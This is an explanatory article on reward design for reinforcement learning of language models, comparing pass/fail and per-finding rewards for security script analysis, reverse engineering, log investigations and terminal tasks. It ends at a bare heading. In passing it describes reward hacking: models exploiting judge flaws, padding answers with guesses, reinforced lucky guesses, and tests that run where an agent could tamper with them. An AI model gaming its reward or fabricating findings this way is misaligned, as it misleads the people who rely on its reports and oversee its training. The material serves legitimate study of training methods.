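# Splitting the reward for multi-part technical analysis: credit for verified findings, penalties for false and unsupported claims

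## Multi-part analysis tasks and how a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is easy to define for an arithmetic problem with one answer. It is harder to define for technical analysis, because a report on a suspicious script or a software bug contains several parts that can be checked separately, or sub-findings, such as a verdict, some exact values and perhaps a cause, and the report can get some right and others wrong. Designers must choose between a single score of 1 or 0 for the whole report (a pass/fail reward) and a score assembled from its parts (a decomposed reward). Some people favour crediting each verified finding, some favour a single pass/fail score, and others favour crediting the details only if the core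 finding is correct.

### Four reports on one script

The problem is clearest in security analysis. A malicious script contains indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the web address the script downloads its next component from or the file it leaves on the disk. Defenders block the address and search other machines for the file, so a nearly correct value is often useless to them.

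In an invented case, an agent (a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools) receives a harmless script built like a downloader, which the exercise treats as malicious. The answer key, the reference list for grading, holds five sub-findings: the verdict "malicious" and four indicators, which are the web addresses `example.com/loader` and `example.net/config`, the IP address `192.0.2.10` and the file path `%TEMP%\update.dat`. The addresses belong to nobody. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) lists the domain names reserved for examples, and *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (IETF) does the same for IP addresses. Three of the indicators appear in the script as plain text, but the script assembles `example.net/config` piece by piece inside a loop.

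Four reports come back, all with the right verdict.

| Report | Correct indicators | Invented indicators | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 (lacks `example.net/config`) | 0 | 0 |
| C | the same 3 as B | 2 (`example.org/panel`, `198.51.100.7`) | 0 |
| D | none; states that the values are unknown | 0 | 0 |

A defender could act on B immediately. C would lead someone to investigate two addresses unrelated to the script. D is of little use for blocking anything, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. The pass/fail reward is 0 for all three.

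Models usually produce incomplete reports on the real version of this task. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 634 malicious scripts. Two security experts labeled the indicators by hand, and the models had to recover them without running the code. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached an F1 score of 65.4 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of reported indicators that are correct) with recall (the share of the answer key that the report recovers). Terra found 91.7% of the indicators that appeared in plain text. The three strongest models found between 31% and 46% of the indicators that required following the script's logic, and values built in loops were the hardest to find.

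### From rollout to update

Many of the training runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that the Chinese company DeepSeek later used for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A training step runs like this:

1. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. Sampling involves chance, so the attempts differ. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step, which makes 512 rollouts.
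2. A verifier scores each rollout. The score is the reward.
3. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group and computes an advantage for each rollout.
4. The algorithm changes the model's weights. The tokens (word fragments) of a rollout with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and a further term, the KL penalty, pulls the model back towards an earlier copy of itself.

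The advantage of rollout *i* in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G is

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose reports A, B, C and D are the four rollouts in one group, with pass/fail rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and B, C and D each get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (The sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives 1.5 and −0.5, but the choice doesn't affect anything below.) *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for pass/fail groups, where the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, here √3.

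The update therefore pushes the model away from the careful report B exactly as hard as from report C, which contains two invented indicators. Basic GRPO also gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so the update pushes the probabilities of C's three real indicators and its two invented ones in the same direction.

### When every rollout fails

A group without a report like A might contain two copies of B, one C and one D. The rewards are then 0, 0, 0, 0. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, so that the result is 0 instead of an undefined 0/0. The rewards therefore give no reason to make any rollout more or less likely. Removing the division does not help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the plain difference from the mean,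 and its all-fail groups still provide no reward signal. Only the KL penalty remains, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, and some training runs, including the one in *AgentMath*, omit it.

The rollouts in such a group can fail in quite different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight rollouts by a model with access to a code interpreter. Four used up their budget of 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth made only one call, which failed. The other three used the interpreter for all eight permitted turns and settled on a program with a logical flaw. A teacher would treat these failures differently, but GRPO with a pass/fail reward assigns all eight rollouts an advantage of zero.

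Tasks with many parts run into this problem more often than tasks with one, because every part has to be right. Suppose that the agent always gets the verdict, never invents anything, and finds each of the four indicators half the time, independently. A typical report then contains two correct indicators, but only one report in sixteen is complete. In a group of eight, the chance of at least one complete report is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. The other 60% of groups carry no signal. *DRIFT* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to single-answer problems. It finds that when the success rate is between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong rollouts. Groups in which every rollout is right also carry no signal, though this matters less on hard analysis tasks.

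It is less certain how much this harms training in practice. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO produced at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts on only about 35% of the hard problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and a model's performance across training checkpoints. That is consistent with all-fail groups holding training back, but a weaker model also fails more problems, so the correlation does not show which causes which.

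Several remedies keep the pass/fail score. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some of them: one method discards uniform groups and samples replacements, another predicts which tasks will be uninformative and skips them, and a third builds an artificial advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token. Li, Yu and Wang (2026) tried skipping tasks in *From SFT to RL*, where they trained a model to detect software vulnerabilities. They removed the cases that the starting model got right in all eight attempts or in none, which cut the training data so much that performance fell. A decomposed reward changes the scoring itself by giving B, C and D different scores.

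### What does the scoring

Any such reward needs a verifier, and three kinds are in common use.

An exact-match verifier is a program that compares a value with the answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* had the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a program could find and check it. Exact matching suits IP addresses and domain names, but someone still has to decide which values count as the same. For example, Kim and colleagues ignore the query string of a web address (the part after the question mark) because it does not change which endpoint the script contacts.

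An executed test runs what the model wrote. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* compiled the code and ran it on prepared test cases. Such tests are harder to get in security. Li and colleagues explain that many vulnerabilities are difficult to reproduce and occur only in particular software versions, so a large training set with working test environments is expensive to build.

The third option is to have a second language model, called an LLM judge, read the report. Li and colleagues used one to check whether a model's explanation of a vulnerability agreed with the official description and the code change that fixed it. A string comparison cannot do this, because two correct explanations may share hardly any words. The judge can also make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because, in large-scale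 training, the model tended to find ways to raise its reward without improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking. Those reward models were trained to output a score, so they differ somewhat from a judge given explicit instructions, but the risk applies to judges too.

Those instructions often take the form of a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for one task that the judge checks one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI in 2022, which used a fixed set of written principles to guide an AI's feedback on other AI outputs, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned written safety rules directly into reward. The natural starting point for task-specific rubrics is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model use reference answers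 to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific questions, then trained a small model on the resulting scores with GRPO. Rubric rewards have since been extended to agents that search and use tools.

The general form is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each c is 1 if the report meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues note that an ordinary pass/fail check is the special case with a single criterion. So the formula can express both sides' positions, and they disagree about which criteria to list and how to weight them.

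A list with one criterion of weight 1 for each of the five sub-findings gives the four reports scores of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.2 for D. B and C still tie because no criterion covers invented indicators. Adding a sixth criterion of weight 1, "the report names no indicator outside the answer key", changes the scores to 1.00 for A, 0.83 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.33 for D. The group B, B, C, D, which gave no training signal before, now yields advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The algorithm can therefore learn from this group, but it most strongly discourages D, the only report that admitted ignorance. D scores higher than C only if the sixth criterion has a weight above 3.

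Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over a judge that only rated each answer from 1 to 10. Their best-performing variant gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single overall rating, and they found fixed weighted sums more brittle. The result is therefore stronger evidence for telling a judge what to look for than for adding up separate scores.

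A decomposed reward does not need an LLM judge either. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on script analysis using a verifiable reward with separate terms for precision and recall, and smaller terms for the report's verdict, format and consistency.

### Missing, false and unsupported

People call a report "wrong" for three different reasons, and a reward has to treat them separately.

A missing finding is an item in the answer key that the report lacks, like `example.net/config` in report B. Missing findings lower recall: reports B and C each recover three of the four indicators, so both have a recall of 75%.

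A false claim is a stated finding that is wrong, like the two extra addresses in report C. False claims lower precision, which is 100% for B and 60% for C. A reward based on recall alone would be equal for the two reports, and a model trained on it could increase its reward by listing as many addresses as possible.

An unsupported claim is one that the agent's evidence does not establish, whether or not it is true. Suppose a fifth agent reads the three plain-text indicators but never works through the loop. It guesses that the missing address is `example.net/config`, because downloaders often have a second address of that sort, and it is right. Its report is identical to A. An exact-match verifier gives it full marks because the verifier checks only the value against the answer key, not how the agent arrived at it. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in vulnerability detection, where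 a model can name a common flaw such as a buffer overflow after faulty reasoning and still receive the reward.

A claim can be false, unsupported, or both. Kim and colleagues sorted the false indicators in their experiment by whether each one could be traced to the script. A domain missing its first few characters, for instance, is false but clearly comes from the script. Other false indicators had no connection to it. Smaller models often copied the sample indicators from their instructions, and these copies made up 53% of the false indicators from one 80-billion-parameter model, against about 8% from a 480-billion-parameter model of the same family. The sorting covers only false indicators, so it leaves out lucky guesses, which are correct but unsupported.

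GRPO can strongly reinforce a lucky guess. If one rollout in a group of sixteen matches the answer key and the other fifteen fail, the square-root rule gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, whether it decoded the loop or guessed. That is more than twice report A's advantage in its group of four.

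## The case for crediting each verified finding

The agent in the earlier example finds each of four indicators half the time. Under a pass/fail reward, 60% of its groups of eight rollouts carry no signal. If the reward counts correct indicators, a group carries no signal only when all eight reports find the same number, which happens in fewer than one group in 2,000. The reports are the same under both rewards, but counting gives the training algorithm more information about how they differ.

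Partial credit means rewarding the correct sub-findings in a report that isn't fully correct. The main argument for it is that pass/fail scoring discards information about partly correct work. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, make this argument for software work in a Linux terminal. Many of their training tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so complete successes were rare, and an attempt that met half the requirements received the same zero as one that met none. They add that one batch of attempts takes hundreds of hours on isolated cloud machines, yet a pass/fail score returns only one bit of information per attempt. One bit is the most such a score can return. The four-indicator agent completes one report in sixteen, so its result is nearly always "fail" and carries about 0.34 bits on average, while the number of correct indicators carries about 2.0 bits.

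The argument also requires that someone can check each part of the task separately, and that a correct part is either useful alone or a step towards the whole. Script analysis easily meets the second condition, because a defender can block one address without knowing the others. It is less obvious that a task with a single final answer meets it.

### Near misses behind a single flag

Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The usual test for agents is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must understand a program's logic to recover a secret string, the flag. A computer can check the flag instantly, so most evaluations report only the solve rate, the share of challenges whose flag the agent recovered.

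Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, argue that the solve rate is too coarse for this work. It falls towards zero for every model on hard challenges, where a comparison would be most useful. It also doesn't show where an attempt failed. An agent that recovered the program's core algorithm and stopped one step short of a solution scores the same as an agent that never parsed the file. And a correct flag doesn't prove that the agent analysed anything, because people publish solutions online and models train on them. In their tests, models reproduced flags from the picoCTF challenge collection after reading only the challenge descriptions. There was very little of this with a second collection, NYU-CTF.

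These criticisms of measurement also apply to training. When the solve rate is near zero, there will be groups in which every rollout fails. If a near miss and a non-starter get the same score, they also get the same advantage. Memorized flags are a separate problem because a pass/fail reward would reinforce recalling a published solution as strongly as real analysis.

Their alternative follows an attempt through eight stages, which they derived from studies of how human analysts work.

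| Stage | What the agent has done | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Identified the file format, architecture and protections | Fixed rules |
| Surface mapping | Disassembled or decompiled the program | Fixed rules |
| Control flow | Understood the branches that matter | LLM judge |
| Algorithm recognized | Spotted the core transformation, such as a loop that combines each byte with a constant | LLM judge |
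| Algorithm named | Identified the transformation, for instance as the RC4 cipher | LLM judge |
| Constraints | Stated what a correct input must satisfy | LLM judge |
| Solver | Built a program that computes the answer | Fixed rules |
| Flag | Produced the correct flag | Fixed rules |

The rules apply only to commands the agent executed, so an agent can't pass a stage by mentioning a tool in its plan. The judge receives a short sketch of the solution without the flag and isn't told whether the attempt succeeded. Benkraouda and colleagues applied the scheme to nine models on 88 challenges. On the hard challenges, agents typically recovered the program's structure and then stalled at the stages that require understanding. A larger budget or more reasoning effort helped few of them.

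So failed attempts differ in ways a teacher would care about, but that doesn't mean these eight stages would make a good reward. Benkraouda and colleagues built them for evaluation, where the agent has no reason to aim at them. Running a standard triage tool is enough to confirm the triage stage, so a model in training could collect that credit with one command and ignore the output. Credit for four of the other seven stages would depend on an LLM judging whether the agent had understood something. It would be safer to reward the agent for finding a web address that matches an answer key.

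### A reward for script analysis, term by term

Kim and colleagues designed their training reward around such matches. It adds up five terms.

| Term | Weight | What earns the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 | Output that a program can parse, with full credit only if it includes a status block |
| Verdict | 1 | The correct label, malicious or benign |
| Self-consistency | 2 | Agreement between the status block and the indicators that the report lists |
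| Indicator precision | 4 | A high share of correct indicators among those reported |
| Indicator recall | 4 | A high share of the reference indicators recovered |

A report can earn up to 11.5 points, 8 of them from the indicators, so a report with no indicators can still earn 3.5.

In the status block, the model declares each type of indicator (host name, IP address, file or web address) present, absent or suspected. "Suspected" is for cases where the evidence is strong but the model tried and failed to decode the value. The report loses self-consistency credit if the model declares a type absent and then lists an indicator of that type, or declares it present and lists none. This check compares the report only with itself. Report C would lose nothing here for its two invented addresses, because the model declared addresses present and listed some.

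The suspected status matters for abstention, which means saying that a value is unknown, or leaving it out, instead of guessing. Kim and colleagues give this status a small recall credit of 0.10, whereas under the simple rubrics in the previous section, admitting that an indicator was unknown earned nothing for that indicator.

Precision and recall both depend on the reference list, and the researchers did not have hand-verified labels for training, as they did for their benchmark. They took "gold" labels from existing malware reports, which can omit indicators that are visible in the script and include others that appear only when someone runs it. They then added "silver" candidates extracted by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A match counts 1.0 if the indicator is in both sets, 0.85 if it is only in the gold set and 0.40 if it is only in the silver set. (They define the silver set as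 candidates missing from the gold set, so strictly no indicator could be in both. Presumably the scoring uses the stronger model's full list.) The weights hedge against bad labels, but a model can recover a real address and get less than half the credit because the malware report omitted it.

Two further rules stop the model from raising its recall by listing everything that looks like an address. If a report contains only false indicators, its precision becomes negative, down to −0.45, which costs up to 1.8 points after weighting. The penalty is heavier when the script has no gold indicators at all, so that the model fabricated something where there was nothing to find, than when it missed real ones. If a report mixes correct and false indicators, the reward reduces its recall:

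adjusted recall = recall / (1 + 0.65E)

where E is the number of false indicators. Reports B and C both start with a recall of 0.75. B keeps it, while C's two false indicators reduce it to 0.75 / 2.3, or about 0.33. This calculation treats all the indicators as one list with match weights of 1.0, whereas the actual reward computes the scores for each type and averages them.

The table below shows the totals for the four reports, with the same simplification. It assumes that every report has a complete and consistent status block, and that D marks all its missing values as suspected.

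| Report | Format, verdict and consistency | Precision × 4 | Recall × 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| D | 3.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.9 |

C's total may be slightly too high, because Kim and colleagues also list a coefficient of 1.2 on false indicators in the precision term but don't give the formula.

The gap between B and C is now 3.3 points out of 11.5. In the group B, B, C, D, the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Under the six-criterion rubric, C had an advantage of zero, so the update did not discourage it despite its invented addresses. Now C's advantage is negative, so the update does discourage it. The algorithm still discourages D most, which supporters of partial credit can reasonably accept, since D contains nothing that a defender could block. A report that listed only invented addresses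 could fall to about 1.7 points, well below D.

The rule penalizes the first false indicator most. Adding one to B lowers its score by about 2.2 points, and adding a second lowers it by another 1.1. Finding the missing fourth indicator adds 1 point, so guessing at it raises the expected score only if the model is right more than about 69% of the time.

### What the training changed

Kim and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. They first gave it supervised fine-tuning, training it to imitate 1,823 example answers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per script, for 500 steps on short scripts and another 500 on longer ones. The malicious training scripts were all JavaScript from 2015 and 2016.

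The effect depended on how the script concealed the indicator. Kim and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- *Direct* indicators appear in the script as plain text.
- *Fixed-transform* indicators need a standard operation, such as joining pieces of text or decoding Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits.
- *Program-dependent* indicators require the reader to follow the script's own logic. The address that the invented script assembles in a loop would belong here.

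Training raised recall on Fixed-transform indicators from 17% to 22%. Most of that gain came from putting text back together. Recall rose from 28% to 38% where one such operation was enough, but only from 16% to 19% where the model had to decode a value in one step. Recall on Direct indicators improved modestly. Recall on Program-dependent indicators stayed between 1% and 3% in every version of the model.

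Partial credit can only reinforce a finding that appears in at least one rollout. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered 1.5% of Program-dependent indicators. If its rollouts succeed at about that rate, a group of eight will include a given indicator of this kind at most 11% of the time. In the other groups, all eight reports miss the indicator, so the recall term doesn't distinguish between them on that point. Splitting the reward therefore leaves the all-fail problem in place for individual findings. It helps when the model sometimes gets a finding right, as with the agent that has a 50% chance per indicator, but it does little for a skill the model hardly has.

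Precision rose from 31% to 48% in the version that combined training with string tools, which decode and rearrange text without running the script. The training did not teach the model to use these tools. Training and tools each improved precision by less on their own, so the 17-point gain does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

Even the recall figures don't isolate the effect of the reward. The trained model went through supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and Kim and colleagues report no version that stopped after the first stage, so imitating Gemini's answers might account for most of the improvement in Fixed-transform recall. They also report no run with one term of the reward removed and no run with a pass/fail reward. Readers therefore can't tell whether dividing recall by 1 + 0.65E reduced the number of invented indicators, or whether the self-consistency term should have had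 twice the weight of the verdict.

The study supports the argument's premise. The benchmark has about four distinct indicators per script, and the untrained model recovered 26.5% of them. Complete reports from such a model must be rare, so a pass/fail reward would have given it very little to learn from. No comparison of the two rewards exists, so we don't know how much worse pass/fail would have done.

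### Credit along a path of evidence

An investigation often involves several discoveries on the way to one final answer. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) propose a reward for such investigations. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's Azure cloud and collected the security logs in a database. An agent receives a question about an attack, sends queries to the database and submits an answer.

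The questions come from a graph that links each security alert to the accounts, IP addresses, files and other items it mentions. Each question describes an alert in one part of the graph and asks for an item in another. The shortest path between them provides a reference solution with intermediate results, so nobody has to write milestones for partial credit by hand.

If the final answer is correct, the reward is 1. If it is wrong, the reward for a solution of n steps is

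reward = 0.4c_(n−1) + 0.4²c_(n−2) + … + 0.4^(n−1)c₁

where each c is 1 if the submitted answer contains the result of that step and 0 otherwise. Discoveries close to the final answer are worth the most.

One question begins with a sign-in from an anonymous IP address and asks for the security identifier (SID) of the account behind a suspicious email rule. The reference solution first finds the user's ID in the sign-in records, then uses it to look up the SID. An agent gets 1 for submitting the right SID, 0.4 for submitting only the user ID, and 0 for submitting neither.

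On a path of four steps, the third result is worth 0.4, the second 0.16 and the first 0.064. An agent that reports only the first two gets 0.224, and one that reports all three gets 0.624. However long the path is, the partial credits add up to less than two thirds, so a wrong final answer can't score as well as a right one. In the reward for script analysis, by contrast, the last indicator adds only about as much as the one before it.

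The formula lets the agent take another route, provided it reaches the answer. On the question about the email rule, GPT-4o went from the user ID to a message ID, then to an alert ID, and finally to the SID. It took sixteen actions and earned the full reward. If it had stopped at the message ID and submitted that, it would have earned nothing, because the message ID isn't on the reference path, even though it was real evidence that led to the answer.

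The formula checks only what the agent submits, although Wu and colleagues describe this as a reward for the agent's intermediate steps. An agent that discovers the user ID but leaves it out of a wrong answer gets no credit for it. A model trained on this reward would learn to include its intermediate results in the answer, and the reward does nothing to discourage wrong ones. In one published example, the agent submitted two SIDs, one right and one wrong, and the LLM judge accepted the answer. Security experts whom Wu and colleagues had asked about such cases considered it helpful to narrow the possibilities to two, which is sensible when a person will check both. In training, the same leniency would reward long lists, which Kim and colleagues wrote two rules to prevent.

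So far this reward has been used only to grade agents. The best model that Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average reward of 0.606, which includes partial credit and so isn't the share of questions it solved. They suggest reinforcement learning as future work, partly because their first attempt at imitation, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 253 successful investigations, went badly. The model's score on the attacks in the training data barely changed, and on two held-out attacks it fell from 0.293 to 0.241 and from 0.364 to 0.091. The second drop involves only 11 questions, so its size means little. The failure of imitation is a reason to try another method, but it doesn't show that training on this reward would work.

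### Counting passed checks

The evidence closest to a test of the argument comes from Yang and colleagues, mostly at Tencent, who trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks. In a typical task, the agent must search hundreds of past changes to a program for the one that introduced a defect, repair the defect and prove that the repair works. Hidden tests then inspect the result and report each assertion, or individual check, separately.

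The reward is the number of passed assertions divided by 20:

reward = P / 20

Yang and colleagues divide the number of assertions passed by the same number for every task, so passing 10 out of 20 on a hard task scores 0.5 and passing 2 out of 4 on an easy one scores 0.1. They rejected using the share of assertions passed because it would score both results the same. They gave harder tasks more assertions so that each one would represent roughly the same amount of work, though they describe this as an approximate principle and not a guarantee.

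This reward gives no bonus for finishing a task. The median task has 4 assertions, so a complete solution to it earns 0.2, the same as an agent earns for passing 4 of 20 assertions on a harder task and leaving it broken. An earlier version of the reward gave 1 for a complete solution and at most 0.4 for a partial one, depending on the share of assertions passed. Yang and colleagues kept that version for comparison but report no results from it.

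If the detailed test report is missing, the task falls back to pass/fail and a complete solution earns 1. For a task with 4 assertions, that is five times the reward the same solution would earn with the report. In a sample of the tasks, 93% produced the detailed report, so this probably affects a small share of the training.

The training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and does not need several attempts at the same task. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt, and the algorithm reinforces actions that led to a better score than predicted. The reward is more detailed than a pass/fail score, but it still arrives as one number at the end of the attempt, so the critic has to estimate which of the many actions contributed to it.

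The main benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that scores an agent on the share it solves completely. Yang and colleagues report three PPO runs:

| Training reward | Starting model | Task collection | Score at start | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Base model | 14,601 tasks without detailed test reports | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Passed assertions | Fine-tuned model | 37,484 generated tasks | 49.4% | 59.9% |
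| Passed assertions | Fine-tuned model | 15,000 tasks selected for quality | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The pass/fail run gained 3.4 points but never reached the score of the fine-tuned model that the other two runs started from. The best run with partial credit gained 14.6 points. Since the benchmark itself gives no partial credit, the model must have completed more tasks, not just more parts of tasks. The 64.0% score is probably slightly inflated, because it is the highest among checkpoints that Yang and colleagues evaluated every ten steps on this same benchmark.

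The difference of 11.2 points can't be credited to the reward. Yang and colleagues say the runs also differed in their tasks, their starting model and a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same in training as during the attempt. They identify the missing experiment as a pass/fail run that matches the others in these respects.

The critics also differed, which could explain a good part of the stall. In the pass/fail run, the critic started untrained. For 30 of the 58 steps on record, its predictions were worse than predicting the average score, which adds noise to every update. The run on the 15,000 selected tasks began with a critic that had already been trained, and its predictions, once they settled, accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in scores. A pass/fail run with a good critic might have improved considerably more. The two runs with the same partial-credit reward,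 which used different tasks and different amounts of training, also ended 4.1 points apart, more than the pass/fail run gained in total.

The gains varied with difficulty. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the fine-tuned model and the final model both solved every easy task. The success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. The small gain on hard tasks is awkward for an argument that begins with tasks too hard to solve in full. On a separate set of 100 difficult tasks, however, the share of complete solutions rose from 28.3% to 38.0%. Partial credit seems to have helped most where the model was already close to a full solution, which fits the results for the different kinds of indicator in the script-analysis experiment.

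The training reward climbed from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then hardly moved, while the benchmark score kept rising from around 56% to 64.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model was changing which assertions it passed instead of passing more of them. That is plausible, although they don't show the assertions that would confirm it. A flat average of partial credits is evidently a poor reason to stop such a training run.

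A reward that counts passed checks also gives the agent a reason to keep working. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw attempts grow longer without limit as the agent tried to pass a few more tests. With the larger model, the average attempt grew from about 10 turns to about 21 and then levelled off. Their main protection against reward hacking was to remove tasks before training if, for example, the tests had leaked or the checks were too weak to establish that the agent had done the work. The tests still run on a machine that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering.

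A GRPO run with the same reward on the same 15,000 tasks scored 51.7% after 10 steps and again after 20, while the main PPO run had already reached 56.2% after 10. The researchers attribute this partly to groups in which every attempt fails, which they say provide no signal. That is the usual objection to a pass/fail reward, but it fits this experiment poorly because the reward counts passed assertions. Attempts can all fail and still receive different scores, so a group is uninformative only if every attempt passes the same number. Their other reasons are more convincing. GRPO uses its budget on repeated attempts at a few tasks, while PPO can try many different ones, and GRPO must wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Still, two early checkpoints are too few to establish whether GRPO makes poor use of partial credit on tasks this long or needed more time.

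## The case for one verdict on the whole report

A model rewarded for passed assertions can raise its score without finishing a task. Partial credit is meant to allow this, but critics object to it. When the reward is a sum, a model can increase each term separately, and some terms are much easier to increase than others. Under Kim and colleagues' reward, a report can earn 3.5 points without naming any indicators. With one label for the whole report, a model can gain only by turning a failing report into a passing one.

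The case for a single verdict is strongest when a language model does the scoring. Eight equally good reports might score between 0.70 and 0.74 because of differences in phrasing. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so those small differences produce advantages as large as if the scores had ranged from 0 to 1, and training reinforces the phrasings that scored higher. A pass/fail label would probably give all eight reports the same reward and cause no update. However, when that label is the only one, a report that exploits a flaw in the pass/fail check earns the full reward.

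Most of the evidence comes from factual question answering, where the aim is to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

### A reward for containing no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers collect real user requests that call for facts. They search the web for each one and store up to ten relevant pages.
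2. The model writes eight answers to a request.
3. For each answer, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, the answer and the passages together and looks for a contradiction.
5. The reward is 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

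The verifier is told not to treat omissions, or statements that the passages don't mention, as errors. This makes the reward quite different from the pass/fail reward in the earlier sections, which required a complete report. Suppose the verifier had the answer key for the invented script and treated any unlisted address as a contradiction. Reports A, B and D would score 1, and C, with its two invented addresses, would score 0. The advantages would be +0.58 for A, B and D, and −1.73 for C. The update would discourage C, the report that misleads people, but it would encourage D, which found no indicators, as strongly as A, which is complete.

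The reward alone doesn't stop a model from answering "I don't know" to everything, so Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. If the starting model usually answers a question correctly, giving up that answer moves the model away from its starting point and gains no reward. In one test, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 let the model drift into short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. They still trained their larger model at 0.001, so the safe value presumably differs between models.

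### Results against a continuous score

The main baseline in their experiments was VeriScore, an automated method that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against retrieved documents. It gives a continuous score when used as a reward. The other baselines were an LLM judge that rated each answer from 0 to 10, fine-tuning on the most factual answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

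| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the binary reward beat VeriScore by only 3.1 points. Nearly all of that difference came from the test set that asks for biographies. On the other test set, the two rewards finished at 29.2% and 29.5%. The gap was wider for the smaller Qwen3-4B, at 37.7% against 46.9%.

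The difference is clearer on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model. The model trained with VeriScore lost 12.5 points, and the one trained with the binary reward lost 0.8. Reasoning and coding scores hardly changed under either reward.

Training with the binary reward typically took 2,000 steps, while Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 because the model's general skills were getting worse. The extra steps may account for some of the binary reward's lead on hallucinations. The early stop also counts against VeriScore, since a reward is worse if it damages the model sooner. The stopping rule was to end training once any general benchmark had fallen by more than 10%, yet the reported VeriScore model had lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

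On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Together with the error rates, these figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, while wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so training had not changed how much it knew.

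Long answers changed in a similar way. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped claims it was getting wrong.

### Scoring precision, detail and relevance separately

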